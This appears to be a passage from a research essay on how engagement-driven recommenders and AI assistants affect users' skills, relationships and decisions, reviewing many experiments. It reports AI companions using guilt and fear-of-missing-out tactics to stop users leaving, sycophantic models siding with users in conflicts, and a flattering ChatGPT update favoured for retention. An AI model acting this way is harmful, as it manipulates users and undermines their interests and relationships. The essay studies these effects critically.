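All three changes lengthen the average session from six items to nine. She gains from the first change and loses from the other two, but a company that looks only at average session length cannot tell them apart. The padded content is like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the engagement-maximizing content can be worse for the user than the best available content in only these two ways, by being more moreish or by holding her interest for longer while giving her less value per item.

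As the platform raises p from the starting point, sessions lengthen until p reaches about 0.91, where the average session is 15 items long and the user's net utility is zero. If p rises any further, she quits and engagement drops to zero. When a platform can vary only moreishness, the setting that maximizes engagement always leaves the user with no net benefit.

In the model, maximizing engagement gives users nearly the best result available if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value per item. A platform can test for moreish content by suggesting a break during a session. Users who are still interested will carry on, while those who stayed only out of impulse get a chance to leave, so a sharp fall in session length suggests that the content is moreish. Surveys that ask people how long they meant to stay provide similar evidence. But reducing regretted time is not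 a safe target in itself, because regretted time is also zero for people who never open the app.

Long-term goods enter these formulas through W. If the feed takes time from practice, W should include what that practice would have added to the learner's later years. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that users can judge correctly, on average, whether a visit is worth it. A learner who forgets about fluency may put W at 1 when it is really 2. With the content that is harder to put down, she would estimate her net utility at 6 instead of −3, and she would keep coming back.

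### What it costs users to steer the system

A user who sees the problem can try to correct it by skipping the comedy until the feed changes. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) calculated how much foresight this takes. In the model, the algorithm optimizes for longer engagement and can recommend two kinds of item. Item a is tempting and keeps everyone engaged for longer. Item b is more rewarding for some users, including the learner. Her reflective self chooses whether to engage, but her impulsive self determines for how long.

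If she engages with everything, the algorithm has no reason to show her b. To change its recommendations she has to refuse a often enough that it becomes the less profitable item, and each refusal costs her the smaller reward she would have had from a. When enough of the audience prefers a, so that the algorithm shows it by default, refusing is worthwhile for her only if her planning horizon, counted in recommendations, exceeds

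r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

where r(a) and r(b) are the rewards she gets from each item. If a lesson is worth 10 to her and a sketch 8, she must look more than 5 recommendations ahead. If the sketch is worth 9.5, the figure is 20. The burden is therefore greatest when the tempting item is nearly as good as the better one. Users with shorter horizons go along with the algorithm, and their losses grow for as long as they use it.

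Shirali also finds that this threshold falls when the user can send a small signal at a slight loss to herself. Suppose sketches hold her attention twice as long as lessons, and she loses 1 point by pressing a button to show disinterest. With rewards of 10 and 8, the required horizon falls from 5 recommendations to 3.5. The button works because she no longer has to express her whole preference by refusing content. X already predicts presses of "not interested", but such a button helps only if the ranking gives it enough weight.

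These results probably understate how hard it is to steer towards a long-term good, because Shirali assumes that users know their own rewards and that the algorithm correctly infers their strategies. Much of the reward from a Portuguese lesson arrives years later, but a learner who counts only tonight's enjoyment would rate the sketch above the lesson and see no reason to steer the algorithm towards lessons.

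### Whether dissatisfied users leave

The strongest argument against this concern is that people can stop using a product that does them no good. A company that wants to keep customers for years must therefore serve their lasting interests, and retention would protect users even if clicks and ratings do not. OpenAI makes this argument in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). The company says it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly because returning shows that the product is useful. It reasons that if ChatGPT really helps people, they will want to subscribe for the long term, so the company's goals match theirs.

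Retention corrects some of the mistakes that quicker signals cause. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) describes a job-matching platform whose ranking was built to maximise matches. Users who got too few matches tended to leave, so the platform adjusted the ranking to favour those at risk. In the experiment that followed, fewer users left, but the difference was too uncertain to establish an effect. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) is about content that people tolerate but don't really want. Changing how the system labelled those reactions for training raised retention and reduced users' wasted effort. In both cases, disappointed users could tell fairly soon that something was wrong.

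Data on return visits can also expose shallow engagement. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) found that saving items and exploring varied content in depth predicted retention, while skimming large amounts of content was often a misleading predictor. Users also returned sooner after longer sessions, by about 2.7 hours at the median with a 20-minute cut-off. These are correlations, and keen users may do more of everything. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a platform learns something by tracking how many people stay away as well as how long the others spend on it. Longer sessions among fewer users suggest that the content has become harder to put down and less worthwhile.

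But the threat that users will leave does little to protect them. In that model the learner quits only when her net utility falls below zero, so a company could cut it from 9 points to almost zero without losing her. Competition may help if a rival offers something better and switching is easy, but she still has to notice what she is missing. After three years with a pleasant feed, she can't see how much she would have learned with a different one, and she may conclude that she has no gift for languages.

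People may also stay despite noticing something they dislike. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied how chatbots sold as friends or partners respond when a user says goodbye. A language model played the user in 1,200 conversations across six popular apps. In 37% of them, the app answered the farewell with an emotional tactic, such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss out on something. In experiments with human participants, such tactics increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Hinting that they would miss out made people more curious, but they enjoyed the chat no more than a control group did.

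Another 1,137 people read a short exchange with a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it, on a scale that ran to 100. The average was 46 after a neutral goodbye, 74 after the chatbot tried to restrain the user, and 43 after the curiosity hook. The difference between the hook and the neutral goodbye was not statistically significant, although readers rated the hook as more manipulative. Intentions about a fictional app may not match what real users do, but these results suggest that the risk of losing users deters a company from annoying people much more than from wasting their time.

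Sometimes the harmful feature itself raises retention, so removing it can make the metric worse. OpenAI tested its flattering ChatGPT update on some users before releasing it in April 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing four employees, report that those users preferred its answers and were more likely to return each day. A team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that the model was too eager to validate people, but the company relied on the test results. It withdrew the update within a weekend because of loud complaints, before any fall in use could have prompted it to. OpenAI later replaced the model with a less validating one, GPT-5. That October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

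Users may also stay on a platform because leaving would be worse for them while everyone else remains. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) ran experiments about TikTok and Instagram with college students, whose answers had real consequences. The standard measure, which takes other people's use as fixed, showed that the platforms benefited the students. Once the researchers included the harm that the platforms do to people who stay off them, the total became negative. Some active users would prefer the platform not to exist. *Product market traps in social media* (2026), by the same economists, describes such users as feeling compelled to take part. A product can therefore have high retention and still leave its own users worse off.

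The formula for net utility shows how a product can create a similar trap for one person. If the learner gradually loses her friends because she spends her evenings on a feed, she has less to do when she closes the app, so the outside option W falls. With the content that is harder to put down, a fall in W from 1 to 0.5 raises her net utility from 6 to 10.5. She is now less likely to leave because the rest of her life has become worse, even though the feed has not improved.

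Retention metrics can also count a success as a failure. A language learner who becomes fluent may cancel her subscription because she no longer needs lessons, and a company that tracks only departures would record her as a lost customer. A learner who never becomes fluent may keep paying. OpenAI partly acknowledges this problem when it says that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. Anderson and colleagues point out that retention targets reward continued use even where less use would be the better outcome.

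## Testing the effect on skills and finished projects

An experiment can show whether an assistant weakens a skill, at least over a short period. The tester randomly assigns people to practise with or without the assistant, then measures their performance while the help is available, their performance once it is gone, and their satisfaction at the time. For the language learner, this could mean switching the assistant off, asking her to write an email in Portuguese, and comparing it with emails by similar learners who never had the assistant. If the assistant raises satisfaction and aided performance but lowers unaided performance, a company that trains on ratings and completed tasks could make her Portuguese worse while its own figures improve.

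The comparison group matters because most people do worse when they lose help. Someone who writes perfect emails with the assistant and mediocre ones without it may still have improved more than someone who practised alone from the start.

Companies' own logs mostly cover work done with AI assistance, so they show people applying skills they already have but reveal much less about whether people are forming new ones. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) calls this the stock–formation gap. Researchers can observe skills forming in controlled studies, but only on a small scale. The paper does not claim that current evidence proves AI is eroding learning at scale.

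### Solving problems after the AI is gone

Liu, Christian and colleagues ran three experiments of this kind with 1,222 people in the United States (*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, 2026). In the first, 354 participants worked through 15 fraction problems, and some had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had already given the model each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They then removed the sidebar without warning, and everyone attempted the last three problems alone, one of which was an exact repeat of a practice problem.

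In every group, participants saw the correct solution after getting a problem wrong. Their pay did not depend on their answers, and wrong answers carried no penalty. They could also skip problems, and the researchers took skipping as a sign that a participant had stopped trying.

Participants solved more problems and skipped fewer than the control group when they had the AI. They did the last three problems without it, solving 57% and skipping 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

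The first experiment probably exaggerates the damage. The researchers wanted to analyse only people who could do basic fractions, so they excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems. But participants with the AI could pass by copying its answers. Together with a simple attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. The control group therefore lost many more of its weakest members than the AI group did, which would have produced a gap even if the AI had no effect.

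A second experiment, with 667 new participants, corrected this. Everyone first did three easy problems without help, and the researchers used those to decide whom to exclude. Exclusion rates were similar, at 11.7% in the AI group and 12.9% in the control group. The control group also got a sidebar, with worked solutions to the three easy problems, and lost it when the AI group lost GPT-5. A third experiment, with 201 people, replaced fractions with reading questions like those in American college admissions tests. Participants answered five questions with or without the AI and then three alone.

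| Experiment | People analysed (AI, control) | Solved alone, AI group | Solved alone, control | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 185, 120 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 308, 277 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 85, 83 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The second experiment gives the most trustworthy estimate for fractions, a loss of 6 percentage points rather than 17. That loss is statistically significant, but the difference in skipping is not (p = 0.24), so this experiment does not confirm that AI made the group as a whole less persistent. Both differences are significant in the reading experiment, which had a much smaller sample.

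Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner. Instant answers may change their sense of how long a problem should take, and people who rarely struggle through a problem alone may not find out that they can. The control group had also spent the session practising, which may explain some of the gap in solve rates. Frustration may have contributed too, because losing an assistant that answers everything is more annoying than losing a panel of solutions one has already read. The test came right after the AI was removed, so it is unknown whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

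### Taking answers and taking hints

After the second experiment, the researchers asked people in the AI group how they had used it.

| Use of the AI | People | Solved alone | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Control group | 277 | 77% | 7% |

The harm is concentrated among people who took answers, while those who took hints did about as well as the control group. All four groups had done about equally well on the easy problems at the start. But people chose how to use the AI, and those who turn down an offer of answers are probably unusual in other ways, as are those who accept every one. Participants who had the AI but ignored it (third row) scored 12 points above the control group, although neither group used AI.

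In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) tried to influence how much help people took by deducting points for it. They gave 124 people puzzles that involved using clues to put six objects in order. People solved them first alone, then for 20 minutes with or without help, then alone again. Each solved puzzle earned a point. Each click on the help button revealed one object's position and deducted 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in another. The "AI" was a simulation that always gave the right position.

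People asked for help about twice as often when it was cheap as when it was expensive. Between the first phase and the last, the number of objects participants placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without help, 1.66 in the group with expensive help and 1.32 in the group with cheap help. This order is consistent with help displacing learning, but the evidence is weak because the difference between cheap help and no help is significant only under a lenient statistical test, and the three groups were equally accurate in the last phase.

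Wu and colleagues found a clearer pattern in how people spent their time. Those who spent a larger share of it working on a puzzle before asking for help tended to gain more skill. The number of requests did not predict gains after controlling for initial ability. Scores from the middle phase overestimated how well AI users would later do alone and underestimated how well everyone else would do. A company that judged its users' skill from aided work would also overestimate it.

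Programmers learning a new tool showed a similar split. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Half could consult an assistant built on GPT-4o. They did not finish significantly faster than the other half, and they scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz taken afterwards without AI. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without the assistant had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves.

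Screen recordings showed that people used the assistant in six ways. Average quiz scores ranged from 24% to 39% for the three ways in which people relied on it most, such as having it write all the code or repeatedly asking it to fix mistakes. Averages ranged from 65% to 86% for the three in which people asked for explanations. Some of the high scorers also had the assistant write their code, but then questioned it until they understood the result. Only two to seven people used it in each way, and again they had chosen how to use it themselves.

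In pilot studies for this experiment, between 25% and 35% of participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway, despite explicit instructions. Shen and Tamkin switched to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings. Ordinary course grades are also a weak measure of skill because, as Chirikov (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, AI tools can do the graded work.

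An experimenter has to assign the style of help at random to find out whether it causes the difference. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024) did this with nearly a thousand high school students in mathematics classes. Some practised with a standard chat interface to GPT-4, others with a version whose instructions were meant to protect learning, and others with neither. During practice, the standard version improved performance by 48% and the protective version by 127%. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used the standard version did 17% worse than those who had practised without AI. The protective version largely avoided that harm, but its advantage during practice did not carry over.

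A trial at a Chilean university changed how students used its chatbot, but not the chatbot itself. In the first stage, messages encouraging students to use the chatbot raised reported use by 11 percentage points but did not improve their midterm results. J-PAL's *Guiding College Students’ AI use Improves Learning* describes the second stage, in which randomly chosen students received three emails before the final exam about how to use the chatbot. The emails suggested asking it to act as an econometrics tutor, explain concepts step by step, set practice questions and look for mistakes in the student's reasoning. These students scored 0.22 standard deviations higher, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile. This is better evidence than the comparison between people who took answers and people who took hints, because chance decided who received the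 advice.

### Why trials of AI tutors disagree

Results varied widely across the trials reported in 2026. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes one of the more encouraging trials, which involved 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, teachers in half the classes built two of their four weekly lessons around Guided Learning, a tutoring feature of Google's assistant Gemini. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations compared with the other classes, with a plausible range of 0.03 to 0.49. Google was testing its own product, though it hired an outside organisation to write and run the tests. Students who were already strong in mathematics gained most.

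*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. Randomly chosen grades spent their daily remedial mathematics sessions on Khan Academy, an online practice site, with its AI tutor Khanmigo. Scores rose by only 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as one would expect, based on other research, from the same practice without the AI.

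Both tutors were designed to ask guiding questions, so a policy on giving answers cannot explain the difference, but how much students used them might. In Sierra Leone, the teacher introduced each topic, put students in pairs to work on it with Gemini, and then led a discussion. About 69% of students used Gemini for at least the 12 hours Google had asked for. In Tennessee, the tutor was one click away, but students mostly did not use it. The median student sent it a message on a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

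The two trials also had different comparison groups. The control classes in Sierra Leone had standard lessons in a country short of qualified teachers. The control students in Tennessee were in small remedial groups, often with other mathematics software, and this support is harder to improve on. The Sierra Leonean classes that used Gemini also gained pair work and a new lesson structure, so the trial did not isolate the effect of the AI.

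In the largest of these trials, each instructor decided what to build with AI. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, followed about 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied mathematics, statistics and related subjects. The researchers randomly assigned classes to start using AI at once or a term later. Some instructors made coaches that answered questions with questions, and others had students interview simulated managers or customers. Scores on supervised exams without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations. Li and colleagues credit the instructors' knowledge of their own students, and note that earlier studies with worse results had imposed a single tool on instructors. Their explanation is plausible, but the trial did not compare instructors' designs with an imposed tool, and it was too small to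 show which designs worked.

Two experiments found that AI can improve learning even when nobody restricts how students use it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it, with or without off-the-shelf AI. Those with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on an unaided test immediately afterwards, and the gain was still there a week later. The quality of their essays changed little. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave 334 university students a textbook alone, a textbook with an AI tutor they could use only after reading by themselves, or a textbook with unrestricted access to the tutor. The tutor raised unaided scores by 0.23 standard deviations, mainly because of gains among students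 with unrestricted access.

The AI's effect on learning may depend on whether it can do the very thing the student needs to practise, which would fit most of these results. People get better at fractions and debugging by doing them, so an answer from the AI replaces the exercise. When the aim is to understand a new topic, the AI can provide an explanation where the student would otherwise have had a worse one or none. If so, the learner would lose little by asking what the subjunctive is for, and more by having the assistant write her emails. This remains a guess, because no experiment described here varied the type of task while keeping the AI the same.

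Some of the favourable evidence is also weaker than the main results suggest. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), British students preparing for science exams scored 0.33 standard deviations higher with an AI tutor called Medly, but 31% of those who took the first test never took the second. More dropped out of the control group than the tutored group, which could bias the result in either direction depending on who left. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains for students preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, but it counted differences of up to a quarter of a standard deviation as equivalent.

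Almost all of this research concerns assistants. The closest thing to a test of a recommender is *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in which an algorithm chose the order of each student's practice problems in a programming course. Students with personalized sequences scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher on a certification exam than the control group. The trial shows that ranking by itself can affect learning, but it does not show what a general video feed does to a skill, because the algorithm chose only among exercises.

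None of these trials measured mastery over years. A loss after 15 minutes with GPT-5 might grow with daily use, or it might disappear as people learned when to ask for help. Trials that lasted a term or more come closer, but Li and colleagues observed few classes for a second or third term and could not tell whether the gains would persist. Oreopoulos and Low could not determine whether the first year's small gains lasted through the summer. None of the trials followed people who already earned their living by a skill to see whether that skill declined.

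### What satisfaction ratings missed

In the 19-university trial, exam scores rose, but the usual measures of satisfaction did not change detectably. The estimated changes were −0.11 standard deviations for end-of-term course evaluations and −0.07 for recorded engagement, such as attendance or time spent on the course website. A university that relied on those measures would have concluded that the new tools made no difference.

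Students did like the tools when asked about them directly. Sixteen times as many said the AI had improved the course as said it had made it worse. But fewer than half of those invited answered the survey, and control classes had no AI tools to rate. Students who liked the AI also tended to like the course as a whole, so their answers may partly reflect a good mood about both.

Shen and Tamkin found a mismatch in the other direction. Programmers who used the assistant learned less, but both groups reported high enjoyment, so an enjoyment rating would not have shown the loss. Asking about learning did reveal a difference, because participants without the assistant reported having learned more. This result comes from experienced programmers judging a task they had just finished, and may not hold more widely.

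These are only two cases, and the first used imprecise measures while the second had a small sample. They fit the concern about signals that omit a good, since learning rose in one and fell in the other, but people's satisfaction barely reflected either change. They do not show that ratings generally fall when learning rises, and a company could find that the two are more closely related in its own product.

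### Finished projects

There is very little evidence about finished projects. Most trials measure test scores, which are easy to compare because everyone takes the same test. Projects such as a man's history of his town are harder to compare because each person sets his own task and standard.

In the programming experiment, all 26 people with the assistant finished both tasks within 35 minutes, while 4 of the 26 without it ran out of time. The assistant helped people finish but reduced how much they learned. That tradeoff may suit someone who only needs a working program, but it may not suit someone who wants to become a programmer. Similarly, if the assistant wrote most of the town history, the man would have a finished manuscript, but it might not be his own achievement.

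Trials of coaching and reminders come closer to what a long project needs. In *Let's Chat*, Meyer, Page and colleagues tested a non-generative chatbot that messaged students in large undergraduate courses. The messages raised final grades and increased students' use of support such as tutoring. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* studied AI-supported mentoring for disadvantaged students that focused on strategy and reflection and ruled out supplying answers. It measured self-regulation, roughly the ability to plan and monitor one's own work. Both results are promising for projects, but neither study measured whether people finished what they set out to do. A university course also provides deadlines and a syllabus, which someone writing a book at home has to set for himself.

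The experiments on persistence are also relevant, because people have many chances to give up on a long project. But skipping an unpaid fraction problem is very different from abandoning a book. In a direct trial, researchers would first ask people what they wanted to finish, then give a random half of them an assistant that helps with planning. A year or more later, they would check what had become of each project, how much of the work the person had done, and whether people who had dropped their projects still wanted to finish them.

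## Testing the effect on relationships and life decisions

Researchers have no test of friendship comparable to the unaided tests of fractions and coding, so to learn how AI affects relationships they mostly ask people how lonely they feel, how many people they have seen and how satisfying the contact was. If they also record people's ratings of the AI after each conversation, they can check whether the highest-rated version also serves people best over a longer period.

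### Four weeks with a friendly AI

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran this check with 2,028 UK adults, who talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made a version of Llama, Meta's openly available language model, more or less "relationship-seeking" by shifting its internal activity. The most relationship-seeking version joked, simulated emotions, claimed experiences of its own and showed an interest in getting closer to the user. The most relationship-avoiding version was cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five settings, to conversations about either personal matters or UK policy, and to an AI that either did or didn't remember earlier conversations.

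Participants rated the AI after every conversation and answered questions about their attachment to it each week. Before and after the month, they completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact. The researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health. They measured mood only around personal conversations. The table compares the relationship-seeking settings with the relationship-avoiding ones.

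| Measure | Difference | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was (0–100) | +7.40 | Yes |
| How likeable it was (0–100) | +5.44 | Yes |
| How helpful it was (0–100) | +0.22 | No |
| Mood after a conversation | +2.53 points | Yes |
| Feeling understood by the AI (0–100) | +10.34 | Yes |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over (0–100) | +6.04 | Yes |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.83 | Yes |
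| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations | No |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 standard deviations | No |

The averages don't show how responses changed over the month. The relationship-seeking settings led by 11 points on engagingness in the first conversation but by only 4 in the twentieth, as people slowly tired of them and grew to like the colder ones more. The mood benefit of the friendly settings also shrank from session to session. Sadness at the end of the week grew in every group, and faster with the friendly settings, although much of the growth came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. The researchers estimated that a relationship-seeking AI produced one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people.

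A behavioural measure of attachment gave less clear results. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. Goodbyes were most common in the moderately friendly settings but also common in the coldest one, so the friendly and cold settings did not differ on average.

The null results on health are fairly precise. The plausible effect of the friendlier settings on emotional health ranged from 0.05 standard deviations worse to 0.05 better, so they made very little difference in four weeks. But both groups were talking to an AI, and might have done better or worse without one. A second study comes closer to testing this. Its 1,506 participants, all new, had a single conversation, and most returned about a month later. People in the longer trial who discussed policy every weekday ended with slightly better emotional health than this group, by 0.09 standard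 deviations, while those who discussed personal matters were no different. But the researchers did not assign people to the two studies at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. Within the longer trial, where assignment was random, talking about personal matters left people's emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than talking about policy.

A developer who compared these settings on first-day ratings would choose a friendly one. Within a month, that setting would lose most of its advantage in how engaging users found it, and its users would be sadder to leave but no healthier. The developer might not notice the mistake from return visits, because people can also come back out of attachment. The trial could not test this because it paid participants to return.

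Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking and found that it rose over that period. The median 2025 model scored a little over halfway between the unaltered Llama and the most appealing setting. Training on first impressions could produce such a trend, but the scores are not enough to identify its cause.

### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

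An assistant can affect a relationship more directly when someone asks it about an argument. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which later appeared in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Forum users had judged the writer of every post to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

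The researchers then asked 800 people to recall a real conflict and discuss it with an AI for eight rounds. In half of the conditions the AI was sycophantic, meaning it endorsed what participants had done, and in the other half it was not. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the sycophantic AI rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than people who talked to the other one, and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing or changing their behaviour. The differences were larger, at 2.04 and 1.45 points, in an earlier experiment where 804 people read invented conflicts and a single AI reply.

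In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. Training on those ratings would push an assistant towards the replies that made people less willing to apologize.

The researchers measured participants' intentions just after the chat and did not find out who later apologized or whether anyone lost a relationship. Some participants may also have been right not to apologize. Most readers blamed the narrator in the invented conflicts, but the real conflicts were deliberately ambiguous. Still, the AI's sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view, which suggests that the AI gave poor help whoever was at fault.

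In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed people for longer. They assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks. The topics involved questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where uncritical support could do harm.

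People who used the sycophantic AI felt better after their conversations and found them more helpful than people who used the neutral one. But they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, rating them 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. Both groups spent about the same amount of time with others, so the AI seems to have affected how people felt about socializing more than how much they did it. General emotional well-being did not differ between the groups.

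The lower satisfaction may come from comparing other people with the AI. In the neutral group, participants felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the AI. In the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13, and a statistical analysis linked the smaller gap to the lower satisfaction. A separate experiment with 592 people fits this explanation. After one conversation with a sycophantic AI, participants expected to need more effort to make a friend, relative or partner understand them, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough. In another experiment, with 1,099 people, sycophantic AI did not make participants blame the other person more, which rules out that simpler explanation, at least for single conversations.

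The drop in satisfaction is small, and Ibrahim and colleagues had registered the measure in advance as exploratory, so the finding needs to be replicated. The comparison is also only between sycophantic and neutral AI, because satisfaction was measured in surveys between the first and last, which the group without AI did not complete. Sycophantic AI may have lowered people's satisfaction with their friends, or neutral AI may have raised it.

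### Acting on an AI's advice

People act on what an assistant tells them. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 UK adults talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem reported following the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. People were not much more cautious when the stakes were high, and more than 60% still followed the advice.

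The advice brought no measurable gain in well-being over a chat about hobbies. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group, and by the follow-up the two groups were about equal. People who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but the same was true of people who followed advice about a hobby. People who are ready to change something in their lives may be more likely both to take advice and to feel better later.

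The trial gives some reassurance about harm. The researchers judged 0.09% of the AI's messages potentially harmful. A filter stopped these from reaching anyone, but without it 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one. In every group, 6% to 8% of people got worse on short screening tests for depression or anxiety, so those who sought personal advice were no more likely to deteriorate. The sample came from the general population, so the results may not apply to people in crisis or those who talk to an assistant for hours every night.

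The follow-up came too soon to judge how major decisions turned out. Someone who changes career on an AI's advice may be miserable after three weeks but grateful after three years, or the reverse. The trial also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether talking to GPT-4o was better than thinking alone or calling a friend.

The AI's advice may be good. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts compared AI answers with the top-voted human answers on Reddit across two studies with 210 participants. They ranked the AI's answers higher overall and for effectiveness and warmth. GPT-4o did better than the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. Expert rankings are a better guide to quality than the approval of the person who asked, but the experts judged only the text of the advice and did not observe what happened to anyone who took it.

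Even good advice from an AI could have a side effect if people get used to asking for it. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, examined this in 992 people who sought relationship advice from an AI on five consecutive days. One group used an ordinary chatbot that forgot each conversation, another used one with summaries of previous conversations, and a third used one with a profile based on a long survey.

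Personalization mattered less than repeated use. All three groups felt closer to the chatbot and found it more useful as the days passed, and neither personalized version strengthened these trends. Personalization also did not make people accept more impossible suggestions in a test of overreliance. Still, its effects seem to be real but small. In Luettgau's trial, giving the AI personal information raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7% and slightly improved their well-being at follow-up compared with impersonal advice.

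After five days, participants with the ordinary chatbot or the one with memory felt less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice than they had at the start. Those whose chatbot used the survey showed no such decline. They were more comfortable asking experts than the ordinary chatbot group was, but the difference for friends was not statistically significant.

Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working from a survey feels more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a person, but they did not test this explanation. The study also had no group that went without AI, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from the chatbots. Five days of thinking about difficult relationships might make anyone more reluctant to confide in people.

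### Giving up AI for two weeks

The best evidence on whether ordinary AI use affects people's social lives comes from asking users to stop. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or 14 days. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked for new ChatGPT messages from any device. Few participants were looking for a companion, and productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4%.

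During the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. That would move someone from the middle of the sample to about the 46th percentile for loneliness. The 14-day group also had more frequent in-person contact and felt more socially supported. In daily reports, they named more people they had interacted with, and this difference grew over time. Their working hours did not change detectably.

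Participants' accounts suggest several reasons. Some turned to family or colleagues for things they would have asked an AI, such as recipes or ideas for work, though only 7.7% of the written responses mentioned this. Others said they had more free time or paid more attention in conversation. About 42% reported little or no change in their social lives.

If people lose contact because they no longer need each other's help, an assistant can displace a friend even if it doesn't act like one. A language learner who asks an assistant what a Brazilian expression means has one less reason to talk to her Brazilian neighbour. This could explain why Kirk and colleagues found no difference in social health between users of warm and cold versions of an AI, since a cold assistant can answer the question just as well.

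In Zhao's trial, people became a little less lonely and saw others more often, but neither their emotional state nor their broader well-being changed significantly. This is especially relevant to companies considering mood reports as a target, because a company that tested its assistant on mood alone would have concluded that two weeks without it made no difference to its users.

The trial has several weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and those in the 14-day group earned an $80 bonus for staying off AI, compared with $5.71 for the one-day group. They may have expected to become more sociable and answered accordingly, although that expectation should probably have improved their mood reports too. The final survey of the two-week period was completed by 85.9% of the 14-day group but only 74.3% of the one-day group, though adjusting for this gap gave similar estimates.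 The sample also excluded anyone unwilling to give up AI for $40 a week, and those people may depend on it more or get more out of it.

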